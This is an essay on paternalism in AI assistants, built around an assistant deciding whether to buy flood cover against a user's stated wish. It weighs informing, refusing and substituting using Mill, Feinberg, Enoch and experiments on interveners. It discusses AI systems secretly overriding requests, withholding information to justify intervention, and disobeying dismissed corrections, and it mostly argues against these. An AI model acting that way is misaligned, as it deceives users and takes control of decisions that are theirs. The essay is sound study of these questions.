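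Poor calibration also makes informing less valuable. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people became roughly 6 points more accurate after seeing a model's answer to a reasoning question. But their overconfidence about doubled, from 4 points. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised it to nearly three times the original level without significantly improving accuracy. If an assistant's confident manner made its wrong explanations persuade users 50% of the time instead of 20%, informing would be worthwhile only when q was above 38%.

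### One error across millions of users

A person who misjudges floods usually affects one household, but an assistant may give the same wrong estimate to everyone who asks. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident and overrides a million users in the same position as the one in the flood example. If its errors were unrelated, it would be wrong about roughly 100,000 of them. If all its estimates came from the same flood model, it would have a 90% chance of being right about everyone and a 10% chance of being wrong about everyone, in which case the losses would total 240 million before counting k.

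The expected total gain is 246 million either way, so a designer who only adds up expected gains would use the same threshold in both cases. But k is likely to be higher when the errors happen together. A user who finds one unwanted charge may forgive it, whereas a million unwanted charges in the same month could destroy trust in the assistant even among people it had never overridden.

Having many users also makes errors easier to detect. One user learns almost nothing about the risk from a year without a flood, but among a million houses on many different rivers, a 1% risk means about 10,000 flooded houses a year and a 0.1% risk means about 1,000. A designer who keeps records could find out within a year or so which estimate was closer. After that, the designer would have little excuse for relying on the assistant's stated confidence.

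Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could have affected these figures. Sánchez found a weaker correlation of 0.43 across six companies' models, which fell to 0.21 after he corrected the grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities improve.

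Copies of the same model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies. The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 forecasters. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy alone was right 70.2%.

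The user may be a more independent check than another model. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between people's confidence and models' confidence on the same questions. The correlation is for confidence, not errors, but it suggests that people and models are unsure about different things. When a user disagrees about the river, the assistant may learn more by asking what they know about it than by asking another model.

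## Informing, refusing and substituting

### The unsafe bridge

Suppose the assistant is right that the chance of a flood is 1%, and that the user would buy the cover if they believed it. One way to defend buying it for them is to deny that this interferes with their liberty at all. The argument comes from Mill's *On Liberty*, in which a man starts to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks they may seize him and turn him back:

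1. Liberty consists in doing what one desires.
2. The man wants to get across and does not want to fall into the river.
3. If he goes on, he will fall into the river.
4. So pulling him back does not stop him from doing what he desires, and it is no real infringement of his liberty.

The man's wish to step onto the bridge is a derived preference, and Mill sets it aside in favor of the basic preferences behind it. But the argument supports only stopping him, after which he can decide what to do next. Mill doesn't suggest carrying him across by another route. For Fred, the equivalent would be holding back box A for a moment, not handing him box B instead.

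Mill limits the argument to cases where there is no time to warn the man and the harm is certain. If there is only a danger, only the man can judge whether he has a good enough reason to run the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Declining the flood cover fails both tests. The assistant has time to warn the user, and a 1% chance of a flood is far from certain. But Mill's reason for leaving uncertain dangers to the person who runs them assumes that the person knows how great the danger is. Someone who thinks a bridge collapses once in every thousand crossings, when it actually collapses once in every hundred, is weighing the wrong risk against their reasons for crossing. Mill's argument therefore gives the assistant a strong reason to mention the 1%, but doesn't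 permit it to buy the cover.

### A user who has heard the facts and disagrees

Suppose someone has time to shout a warning, and the man hears it but doesn't believe it. He still doesn't want to fall into the river, and he will still fall if he goes on. All four steps of the argument apply to him, so it would also justify seizing him. Mill restricts the argument to cases where there is no time for a warning, so he seems to be protecting something besides people getting what they desire, such as their use of their own judgment.

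The philosopher Joel Feinberg extended this argument in his account of *soft paternalism*, which holds that others may stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is not voluntary enough or they need time to find out whether it is. Ignorance of a relevant fact can make a choice less voluntary, as can coercion or distress. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

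In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg imagines a patient, Richard Roe, who asks Dr. Doe for a drug. The doctor refuses because it would harm him, and Roe replies that it wouldn't. Feinberg thinks the state should back the doctor. When a layman disputes a medical fact, others can presume that he is wrong, and he has not chosen to swallow something harmful. If Roe says instead that the pleasure would be worth the harm, the case for stopping him is much weaker, because he knows what he is choosing.

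If Feinberg is right, a user who has heard about the 1% and rejects it may still not be choosing fully voluntarily. But Feinberg's judgment about Roe depends on the doctor being a recognized authority on drugs. The assistant has only an estimate, and the user may know the river better. Without an authority that both have reason to accept, calling the user's choice involuntary would only mean that the assistant disagrees with it. Dr. Doe also only withholds a drug, rather than secretly giving Roe a different one.

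Others argue that a choice keeps its protection even when it is mistaken. In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Paternalism might give someone more options later, but it still reduces their autonomy because someone else made the decision. *The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that freedom deserves protection even when a choice is defective, and that others should intervene only with the person's consent.

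*How wrong is Paternalism?* disputes the common view that paternalism is wrong all things considered whenever it interferes with autonomy. That view assumes a moral difference between interfering with choices that affect only the chooser and interfering with choices that affect others. The paper argues that neither well-being nor autonomy can adequately explain this difference. If so, the user's informed disagreement is a reason against overriding them, but a great enough harm could outweigh it, though an expected loss of 300 hardly would.

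### The friend and the genie

Yudkowsky would defer to a friend who still disagreed after being informed, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protested. But he wouldn't defer to informed disagreement about a genie that would grant a dangerous wish. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred by giving him such a genie and shooting him.

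The two views are consistent because his deference to friends rests on the faults of human helpers, which a genie might not share. He is also criticizing whoever gives Fred the genie, so his complaint is about design. A warning that Fred can silence with one angry order does little to protect him from a fatal wish.

Like the genie, an assistant carries out the request itself. But current models are often overconfident, so the reasons for deferring apply to them too. Even for the genie, the argument supports refusing a dangerous wish, which leaves Fred as he was, rather than substituting a different one, which takes control of his life.

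Bengtson and Midtgaard reject the common view that paternalism is less wrong in intimate relationships, including the argument that it is less wrong because intimates know more about each other. If they are right, years of conversation could make an assistant's guesses about a user more accurate without making it less wrong to act on them against the user's will.

### A user who prefers not to know

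Mill thinks the law may require sellers to label poisons, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that they are poisonous. That is plausible for poison, but people sometimes prefer not to know. Someone whose parent had an incurable inherited disease may refuse a test for it, and a user might say, "I'm not buying flood cover, and please don't tell me the odds, because I'd only lie awake."

This user has no false belief about the odds. They know there is something they haven't found out and have accepted that it might have changed their mind. The man at the bridge had no idea that anything was wrong, so the argument for stopping him doesn't apply to them.

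The wish not to know could rest on a mistake, though. The user may assume that the news could only be slightly bad, and might want to hear it if they knew that it would affect the decision. An assistant can't easily check this, because if it offers the news only when its estimate is above the break-even chance of 0.5%, the user can infer the answer from the offer. It would do better to ask whether the user wants to hear about risks that might change their plans before it looks anything up, when the question can't reveal anything about the river.

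### Beliefs tied to religion or identity

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, even life-saving ones, because they read the Bible's prohibitions on consuming blood as covering transfusions. In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer use these refusals to argue that doctors should do more than provide information. Information matters because it helps people to hold true beliefs, but a patient who reasons badly can hear all the facts and still hold false ones. Savulescu and Momeyer accept that an autonomous choice may be irrational, but they think it should be based on rational beliefs. They conclude that doctors should help patients to reason about the beliefs behind a refusal, though this doesn't entitle doctors to transfuse a patient by force.

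Mill's argument could be extended to override any religious practice that someone thought mistaken. A doctor who doesn't share the patient's faith could argue that the patient wants eternal life, that refusing blood won't bring it, and that a forced transfusion therefore doesn't thwart what he wants. The man at the bridge would presumably accept an inspection that showed it to be unsafe, but no such inspection can settle what God forbids. And if the patient keeps his belief, the transfusion leaves him alive but convinced that the doctors have violated his body and his faith.

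Savulescu and Momeyer's proposal raises the question of whose standards of rationality the doctor should apply. A patient who has studied the relevant passages for decades may have thought about them much harder than the doctor has. The proposal is easiest to defend when the helper works within the person's own commitments.

Suppose a user declines flood cover because they think their church forbids insurance. If the church's published teaching allows it, the assistant should mention this, because the user is wrong about a fact they care about. If the church does forbid insurance, the flood figures don't settle whether the user should obey. The assistant can still give the 1% figure, since a believer may want to know the risk of keeping a commitment, but it has no basis for correcting the commitment itself.

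### Who has the final say

The philosopher David Enoch (2023) explains how overriding someone's choice can serve what they care about and still undermine part of their autonomy. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* distinguishes two values within autonomy. *Non-alienation* means living in line with one's deep commitments, and *sovereignty* means having the final say. In Enoch's example, he is firmly committed to a diet but gives in to a dessert, and his son takes it away. The son brings Enoch's life closer to his commitments but takes away his control over it.

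An assistant that buys the flood cover does much the same to a user who mainly wants to protect their savings. Informing the user can serve both values, because they have a better chance of acting on their commitments and still make the decision.

Enoch thinks that full autonomy also requires that people live by their commitments because they had the final say. Suppose someone keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and the owner of a cafeteria puts it below eye level to help him. He is still free to take it, and he keeps his commitment, but partly because of where the bacon was. An assistant could do something similar by ticking the box for flood cover and then asking the user to confirm the form. This leaves more of the decision to the user than a refusal does. But a user who confirms without looking ends up insured because of the tick, and still thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1%.

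Enoch rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that paternalism is distinctively wrong because it rests on an insulting judgment about another person's competence. If the evidence supports the belief that someone is making a mistake, it is hard to see how merely holding that belief wrongs them. On this view, an assistant that concludes the user has misjudged the river can wrong the user only by what it does next.

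A defender of the other view could reply that overriding a user's choice usually implies more than the evidence supports. An assistant that buys the cover without telling the user treats them as unable to make good use of the right figure. There may be evidence that the user has the wrong figure, but there is rarely evidence that they couldn't use the right one well.

### Can informing be paternalistic?

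Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, if it comes from distrust of their ability to recognize or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. It can also insult them by conveying that distrust, and intrude on a matter that is theirs to deal with. For example, an assistant might explain what a 1% risk means to a user who has just said they are a hydrologist, or bring up flood cover every time the user opens the form.

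One reply is that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry, rather than their choices, to improve what they believe (Bondy, 2024). Another reply is that arguing with people is part of treating them as equals. Saying nothing because the user might feel patronized would also show distrust, in this case of their ability to take a correction.

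Tsai's point still helps decide how an assistant should inform users. A user who has never seen the flood map lacks evidence, not the capacity to weigh it, so giving the figure and its source once implies nothing insulting. A fifth repetition to someone who has already answered is much harder to defend, because it offers no new evidence and only applies pressure. What the assistant's messages convey matters more here than whether it has motives of its own, such as distrust.

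### What each response leaves to the user

The responses differ in what the user knows afterwards and what they can still do:

| Response | Does the user know what happened to the request? | Can they still get what they asked for? | Do they hear about the possible mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying in silence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Informing, then following their decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing with reasons | Yes | Yes, if they have another way to do it | Yes |
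| Substituting openly | Yes | Only by undoing what the assistant did | Yes |
| Substituting secretly | No | Not until they find out | No |

An open refusal is annoying, but the user can respond to it. They might correct the assistant if it is wrong about the river, mention the raised floor that it didn't know about, fill in the form themselves or switch to another assistant. After a secret purchase they can't do any of this, because they think the assistant has declined the cover. The secret purchase therefore hides any error from the person best placed to notice it.

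Secret substitution also makes the assistant's other work less useful. Suppose the assistant secretly corrects one form in every hundred, saving the user $300 each time. If the user finds out and starts checking every form, and each check takes $5 worth of time, the checking costs $500 per hundred forms, which is more than the correction saves.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), a paper on what it takes for an AI system to benefit people, treats deception as a separate moral wrong. It defines deception as shaping the information available to someone so that they choose what the deceiver prefers, and notes that paternalism often works this way. In the secret purchase, the assistant goes further by making the choice itself and then hiding it.

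Even the minimum standard in *Constructive Alignment*, that a system should not make factual errors worse, rules out the secret purchase. Its formal version applies to each belief b that influences a person's preferences:

E[error(b) after the interaction] ≤ error(b) before it

Suppose the user is 99% sure that they have no flood policy, and error is the squared difference between that confidence and the truth (1 if they have no policy, 0 if they do). The secret purchase raises the error from 0.0001 to about 0.98. The belief also affects what they will want to do, such as whether to make a claim after a flood. The standard therefore forbids the secret purchase, but it allows the assistant to comply without mentioning the 1% risk, because the user's estimate of the risk is then no worse than before.

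Declining to help someone also differs from preventing them from acting, as refusing to fetch box A differs from burning it. Mill lists avoidance, along with advice and persuasion, among the acceptable responses to conduct that concerns only the person acting. An assistant that won't submit the form leaves the user roughly where they would be without an assistant, but one that also blocked the insurer's website would leave them worse off.

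A refusal leaves users less choice when they have fewer alternatives. A blind user may be unable to complete the insurer's form alone, and any user may miss the deadline if the assistant refuses five minutes before it. Mill similarly argues that a tax on alcohol amounts to a prohibition for people who can't afford the higher price. London and Heidari warn that people who come to rely on an AI system for important tasks are especially vulnerable to its failures. An assistant that is going to refuse should therefore do so early, while the user can still make other arrangements.

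### When the assistant can't reach the user

Mill's first limit matters more when an assistant works alone. London and Heidari describe two friends talking on a subway platform, one of whom needs the uptown train. Absorbed in the conversation, he jumps onto a downtown train, and his friend drags him off. They think this kind of interference is justified only if:

1. the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed, given the person's own values,
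2. the person is ignorant of a fact that would change their choice,
3. the helper can't tell them in time for them to choose for themselves, and
4. the burden of the interference does not outweigh the risk it averts.

The first three conditions come from a 1980 account by the philosopher Alan Goldman. The friend would break the fourth by injuring the passenger or stopping the whole train. Interference is unjustified if any condition fails, for example because the helper has misjudged the person's values or could have told them instead. In the flood example, the third condition rules out overriding the user during a conversation, whoever is right about the river.

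Now suppose the user leaves the assistant to submit the form and boards a long flight. They have told it to decline the cover because they remember the insurer's letter as giving a 0.1% chance of a flood, and have said they would buy at 1%. An hour before the deadline, the assistant reads the letter, which gives the chance as 1%. It can't reach the user, and after the deadline they can't add cover until next year. But the insurer allows cancellation within 14 days for a fee of 10.

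| | User wants the cover when told | User still doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant buys it | Insured, with an expected gain of 300 | Loses the fee of 10 |
| Assistant declines it | Misses the expected gain of 300 | Loses nothing |

This purchase comes close to the subway case. The user has said what they would do at 1%, their mistake is about what a letter says, and they can reverse the purchase cheaply. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a system unsure of what someone wants should favor keeping that person's options open, and buying does that better here than declining. The assistant would have to tell the user as soon as they landed, or the purchase would become a secret substitution.

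Small changes to the example would remove the justification. If the user had declined without giving a reason, the assistant wouldn't know what they would choose. If they had already heard the 1% figure and rejected it, they wouldn't be ignorant of it. And if the insurer would accept a late change, the assistant should wait. Yudkowsky wanted even a very powerful AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer rather than guess when people's wishes were too unclear. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, partly because helpers are likely to be overconfident about what others value.

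After the flight, the assistant could explain that the user would have agreed if it had been able to ask. This appeals to *hypothetical consent*, which is puzzling because the user didn't agree to anything. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that it can still make a moral difference, using the same distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty. What the user would have agreed to is good evidence about which choice fits their commitments. But acting on that evidence doesn't give the user the final say, so it is a poor substitute for asking when the assistant can ask, and a worse one when the user has already heard the facts and said no.

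### Consent in advance

The user could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing to corrections beforehand. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs software that tests them with simple math problems to stop them from sending messages while drunk. Another person might have an AI system block scam calls, or stop them from buying gift cards after a suspicious message. London and Heidari argue that these systems are permissible because the person sets them up to prevent specific behavior they expect of themselves, and because the restrictions are limited in time and extent.

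A traveler could similarly tell the assistant, "If you can't reach me and find that I've misread a document, fix it, but don't spend more than 500, and tell me the same day." This is much clearer than asking the assistant to do whatever is best, which would leave it to decide what counts as a mistake.

Consent in advance is harder to interpret when the user later objects. The drunk person will probably demand to send the message, and the software is useful only if it ignores the demand. But the traveler's instruction was for times when the assistant couldn't reach them. If they land, read the letter and still want to cancel, they have made a new decision, and the earlier instruction is no reason for the assistant to resist it.

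Mill's discussion of slavery suggests a limit on how much control a user can hand over to an assistant. He thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Respect for a person's liberty is usually a reason to leave his voluntary choices alone, but someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty. Letting an assistant correct insurance forms is far less serious than slavery, but the same reasoning counts against any consent the user could never withdraw. It doesn't apply to the drunk person, who gets control of their phone back in the morning.

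### Machines that decline commands

Researchers in robotics have proposed rules for machines that sometimes refuse. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should not be able to refuse a command without also being able to justify the refusal. They then propose when the user may overrule it:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
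|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who overrules the machine must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. They can't overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because the bystanders haven't agreed to the risk.

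Under this scheme, an assistant could refuse to submit the form without flood cover, but the user could overrule it by accepting responsibility. Such a refusal is close to informing the user with an extra step. That step might make a hurried user stop and read the explanation, or it might only protect the developer, if users accept liability as carelessly as they accept terms and conditions.

One of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples doesn't fit the table, which lets users accept dangers to themselves. A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. Slavkovik and colleagues think the owner should have no power to overrule the robot here. Mill's limits can explain the exception, because the owner doesn't know about the car and the robot has no time to explain. If the owner knew about the car and had time to think, it would be more plausible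 to let them accept the danger, as the table does.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from guide dogs, whose trainers teach them to disobey unsafe commands. She describes a procedure in five steps, which would apply to the flood cover as follows:

1. Keep in mind the standing goals, such as protecting the user's finances.
2. Interpret the immediate request, which is to decline the cover.
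3. Infer the plan behind it, which is to save 300 on a risk that the user thinks is tiny.
4. Check whether the plan fits the request and the standing goals.
5. If it doesn't, *mediate* by proposing an alternative, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command to prevent harm.

The fifth step covers everything from a polite question to disobedience, so most of the moral difficulty lies in choosing among these responses. Mirsky suggests that disobedience should match the machine's level of autonomy. At the level of a grammar checker, she lets the user accept or reject a correction. But her table of examples for that level includes one that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion.

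That example is hard to defend. The user has seen the correction and rejected it, perhaps because they are quoting a contract that contains the error. Unlike the owner of the guide dog, they had the relevant information and time to consider it. If the tool makes the change anyway and they don't notice, they will sign or send a document that doesn't say what they think it says.

Mirsky also proposes limits for early work on such machines. They should share their users' objectives, act within clearly defined bounds and remain under the ultimate control of their human designers. Sharing objectives wouldn't prevent the dispute about flood cover, because the user and the assistant already want the same thing and disagree only about the river. Ultimate control would belong to the designers, so users would still need their own way to overrule the machine.

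## What people do and accept when someone else is mistaken

The moral arguments mostly favor informing people over overriding them. Economists have tested whether ordinary people share this preference when deciding whether to step in before a stranger makes a mistake. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) had more than 14,000 Americans each make one such decision.

### Informing or removing the choice

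The strangers were workers hired online who were due a bonus. They could choose between 4 dollars for sure and a gamble that paid 10 dollars or nothing, at even odds. The decision-makers, called *spectators*, learned that a worker preferred the gamble only because of a mistaken belief about the odds. One in five of the spectators' decisions took effect.

The workers' mistakes were real. Some had faced a puzzle about a lottery in which 1% of tickets win, and a test that is right for 99% of tickets had identified theirs as a winner. The ticket had only a 50% chance of winning, though it may seem almost certain to win, because out of 10,000 tickets the test would correctly identify 99 of the 100 winners and wrongly identify 99 of the 9,900 losers as winners. Other workers received a wrong figure, such as 75% instead of 50%. Bartling and colleagues used only workers who preferred the gamble in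 these settings but the 4 dollars when they saw the odds stated plainly. This is close to Bernheim's definition of a mistake, though a few workers may have been nearly indifferent and switched for no particular reason.

Each spectator had one way to help, assigned at random. Some could tell the worker the correct odds before the worker chose, which the experimenters call a soft intervention. Others could take the choice away and give the worker the 4 dollars, a hard intervention. Both groups could instead do nothing.

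| Share of spectators who intervened | Worker miscalculated the odds | Worker received the wrong odds |
|---|---|---|
| By giving the correct odds | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| By removing the choice | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Both interventions should end with the worker getting 4 dollars, so spectators who cared only about the result would have been equally willing to use either.

The source of the mistake mattered little. Spectators were 3.5 percentage points less likely to remove the choice when the worker had received the wrong odds than when the worker had been careless, and they were about equally likely to inform the worker in either case. Republicans and other spectators made very similar decisions.

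The spectators who could remove the choice had no way to inform the worker instead. About two-thirds of them still did nothing, leaving the worker to take a gamble they would have rejected had they known the right odds. London and Heidari's conditions are more permissive, since they allow interference when the helper can't inform someone in time and the burden is small enough. But these workers had little to lose. The gamble pays 5 dollars on average, more than the sure bonus, and is worse for them only because they dislike the risk. They would give it up for some sum below 4 dollars, so the mistake costs them less than 4 dollars. Spectators might have decided differently about an uninsured loss of 60,000.

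### What spectators thought was better for the worker

In a second study, Bartling and colleagues repeated both interventions with 6,033 new spectators and with workers who had miscalculated. This time 82.5% gave the correct odds and 35.4% removed the choice. A third group of spectators could not leave the worker a choice and had to assign either the 4 dollars or the gamble. Of these, 69.8% assigned the 4 dollars.

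The third group's decisions are the closest these experiments come to showing which of the two standards of welfare people prefer. About 70% of spectators followed the belief-corrected standard by assigning the 4 dollars, which the worker would want with correct beliefs. The other 30% assigned the gamble the worker currently wants, but they did not necessarily hold the actual-choice standard. Some may have assigned it because it pays more on average, or because they would have taken it themselves. Spectators' own willingness to take risks had much more effect on what they would give the worker than on whether they would tell the worker the odds. Of the spectators who were less willing to take risks, 80% assigned the 4 dollars and 84% were willing to inform the worker, compared with 59% and 81% of those who were more willing to take risks.

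Bartling and colleagues explain most of the decisions with two types of people. A *welfarist* intervenes whenever they think it will leave the worker better off, whatever it does to the worker's freedom to choose. A *libertarian paternalist* intervenes only if it leaves the worker's freedom intact and makes the worker better off by the worker's own preferences. The percentages from the second study give the share of each type:

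| Type of spectator | Informs? | Removes the choice? | How to calculate the share | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarist who thinks the 4 dollars is better for the worker | Yes | Yes | Share who removed the choice | 35.4% |
| Welfarist who thinks the gamble is better for the worker | No | No | 100 − 82.5 | 17.5% |
| Libertarian paternalist | Yes | No | 69.8 − 35.4 | 34.4% |
| Neither type | Yes | No | 82.5 − 69.8 | 12.7% |

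Welfarists therefore make up 52.9% of the sample. The spectators in the last row would assign the gamble if they had to, but they still tell the worker the odds, knowing that the worker will then take the 4 dollars. They seem to value an informed choice enough to accept a result they consider worse.

Informing is popular partly because welfarists and libertarian paternalists can both support it. Libertarian paternalists account for only about half of the opposition to removing the choice, and more than a quarter comes from welfarists who think the worker would be better off with the gamble.

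These shares depend on assumptions, because each spectator made only one decision and nobody's type was directly visible. The most doubtful assumption is that everyone who withheld the odds did so because they thought the gamble was better. Someone who thinks strangers shouldn't interfere would also withhold the odds, and the method would count them as a welfarist. Careless answers cause a similar problem. If one in ten spectators had clicked at random despite passing the attention check, they would account for 5 of the 17.5 points. The estimate for libertarian paternalists is more reliable, because random clicking would add the same amount to both percentages in the subtraction.

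### How much the chooser knows

If people override others because the others know too little, they should do it less when the others know more. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested this in two experiments with students. Students acting as *choice architects* could let another person choose between 15 euros for sure and a gamble, or they could impose either option. The choice architects knew that the gamble had an 80% chance of yielding 20 euros and a 20% chance of yielding nothing.

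In the first experiment, choosers learned about the gamble from a random sample of its results. A chooser who saw five results might find that two paid nothing and conclude that the gamble was much riskier than it was, while one who saw 1,000 would have a very good idea of the odds. Each of the 300 architects decided separately whether to intervene at nine levels of chooser knowledge, from no results to the exact odds. The architects intervened less often the more the chooser knew.

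In the second experiment, 22% of the 600 architects imposed an option when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and fewer than 8% did when the chooser knew the exact odds. Most of the architects who overrode the uninformed chooser must therefore have let the informed one choose. Across both experiments, full information reduced interventions by more than 60%.

This fits Mill's view that ignorance can justify an interference that would otherwise be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about users who argue with their assistants. The informed choosers had learned the odds and had no reason to doubt them, whereas a user who hears the 1% figure and rejects it still believes the chance of a flood is 0.1%. Bartling and colleagues didn't study this situation either, because their spectators could tell a worker the odds but didn't have to decide what to do if the worker refused to believe those odds.

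### When the intervener knows what the chooser would want

Grossmann also had the architects decide for a chooser who knew nothing about the odds, after telling them what that person would choose if fully informed. The architects could therefore give this person what the belief-corrected standard recommends. Of the 600 architects, 188 (31%) intervened, compared with 132 when they didn't know what an equally ignorant chooser would want. This decision always came later in the experiment, which may explain some of the increase. But the 31% is close to the result for American spectators, who also knew what the worker would want and a third of whom removed the choice.

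The architects who intervened didn't always impose what the chooser would have wanted, even when they wanted the same thing themselves:

| Option that both architect and chooser preferred | Architects who intervened | Imposed that option |
|---|---|---|
| 15 euros for sure | 54 | 43 (79.6%) |
| The gamble | 23 | 12 (52.2%) |

The groups are small, but if there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise only about 3% of the time. In the second row, 11 architects preferred the gamble, knew that the chooser would have preferred it too, and imposed the 15 euros anyway. Grossmann suggests that some options seem more "objectively correct" to an intervener, regardless of anyone's preference. Fear of regret could explain this, because an architect who imposes the gamble is partly responsible if it pays nothing. The gamble was also worth only 1 euro more on average.

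Flood cover is the safe option too. If a helper buys it and no flood comes, the user loses 300 and may barely notice, but if the helper declines it and the river floods, the user can blame the helper. People who dislike being responsible for bad luck might favor buying the cover even for a user who would decline it with full information. An assistant that learned from such people when to override a user's choice could pick up the same bias.

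Interveners' own preferences matter as well. When the architects didn't know what an ignorant chooser would want, those who preferred the 15 euros themselves were about 26 percentage points more likely to impose it. This comparison already allows for their beliefs about how popular each option was. Grossmann represents the mixture of motives like this:

W(z) = φ × U(z) + (1 − φ) × V(z)

Here U(z) is 1 if the architect prefers option z and 0 if not, and V(z) is the same for the chooser. The weight φ measures how much the architect's own preference counts. An architect who applied the belief-corrected standard faithfully would have a φ of zero, but the architects' decisions fit a φ of about one third. When the architect and chooser agree, the option they both prefer scores 1 and the other scores 0, whatever φ is, so the formula can't explain why some architects imposed an option that neither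 of them preferred.

### Projecting one's own preferences

Even when choosers have nothing to be mistaken about, people restrict their choices. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, found that interveners behave as if they want other people's choices to match their own aspirations. In their experiment, 303 architects decided which of three payment plans another person could choose from. In one version, the plans were:

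| Plan | Euros today | Euros in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 0 | 15 |
| Middle | 3 | 10 |
| Least patient | 5 | 1 |

The amounts and dates were all visible. Architects could write to the chooser or mark a plan as one they advised against, but they still removed the least patient plan 33% of the time, compared with 12% for the middle plan and 5% for the most patient one. In 65% of the cases where they removed something, they said the shorter menu was better for the chooser. About 38% of architects never removed anything.

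One defense of removing the least patient plan is that people take immediate money against their own better judgment. To test whether the architects were trying to prevent this error, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, so that no plan offered immediate money. Architects then chose slightly more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same, but they removed plans at least as often as before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, which is a preference rather than a false belief.

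Choice architects who were more patient in their own choices imposed more patience on others. Architects also wrongly expected other people to choose much as they did. As a result, patient and impatient architects expected their restrictions to affect choosers about equally often, although the patient architects' restrictions were stricter. Someone who intervenes can therefore impose a personal taste while sincerely believing that most people share it. An AI assistant might do the same if it assumed that every user who turns down insurance has misjudged the risk.

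When architects knew more about a chooser, they gave some weight to what that person wanted. They imposed more patience on choosers who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than on choosers who were impatient and happy about it. An assistant may also be less likely to misread a user who explains why they are declining the cover.

### Keeping someone uninformed

An intervener can also influence a choice by saying nothing. In his second experiment, Grossmann let architects decide whether a chooser would learn the odds, and about 80% shared them. Some architects could impose an option at the same time. Having this power made no difference overall to how often they shared the odds, but those who used it were about 30 percentage points less likely to do so.

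Much of this withholding could be harmless, since someone who no longer has a choice has little use for the odds. But Grossmann estimates that about 3.3% of architects strategically withheld information, apparently to have a better excuse for intervening. An assistant that did the same could mention the flood figure too late for the user to act on it, then cite the user's ignorance as its reason for buying the cover.

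Architects were also about 13 percentage points less likely to inform the chooser when they expected the chooser's errors to favor the option they themselves preferred. Grossmann calls this "paternalism by omission" and suggests it may be why policymakers don't correct exaggerated fears about smoking.

An assistant that favored flood insurance could be similarly tempted to correct a user who thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1% when it is 1%, but say nothing to one who thinks it is 5% when it is 0.1%. The second user would ask for insurance and the assistant would buy it, so nobody would see an overridden request. Only a comparison across many users would show that the assistant corrected underestimates of the risk but not overestimates.

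### From a small bonus to a real request

The American spectators knew the true odds and what the worker would choose knowing those odds. An assistant rarely knows either for certain. Suppose it is 90% sure that its flood estimate is right and 80% sure that the user would want the cover if they accepted the estimate. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are right is 72%. Informing the user depends much less on the second judgment, because a user who accepts the estimate and still doesn't want the cover can decline it.

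The one-third who removed the choice did so under conditions unusually favorable to overriding. Support might well be lower in the flood example, and Grossmann's architects intervened less often when they didn't know what the chooser would want. Higher stakes could raise it. Bartling and colleagues ask whether people would decide differently about other kinds of choice, or when the chooser is their own child.

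Some evidence suggests that the decisions reflect wider attitudes. Spectators who removed the choice agreed slightly more than those who did not, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, that a government can sometimes improve its citizens' well-being by restricting their freedom. The difference is small, so a spectator's decision is only a weak guide to their politics. In Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment, lighter drinkers were more in favor of raising alcohol taxes in a neighboring country, which would cost them nothing.

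Attitudes like these don't settle what is right, because most people could be wrong about when to interfere, just as the architects were wrong about how others would choose. The results also don't show which policies work best, because Bartling and colleagues designed both interventions to bring the worker the same 4 dollars. Their experiment therefore can't confirm what Urban (2025) suggests in *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic prefernces*, a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics. Urban writes that the most effective policies may be those that empower individuals instead of restricting them, which may still be true.

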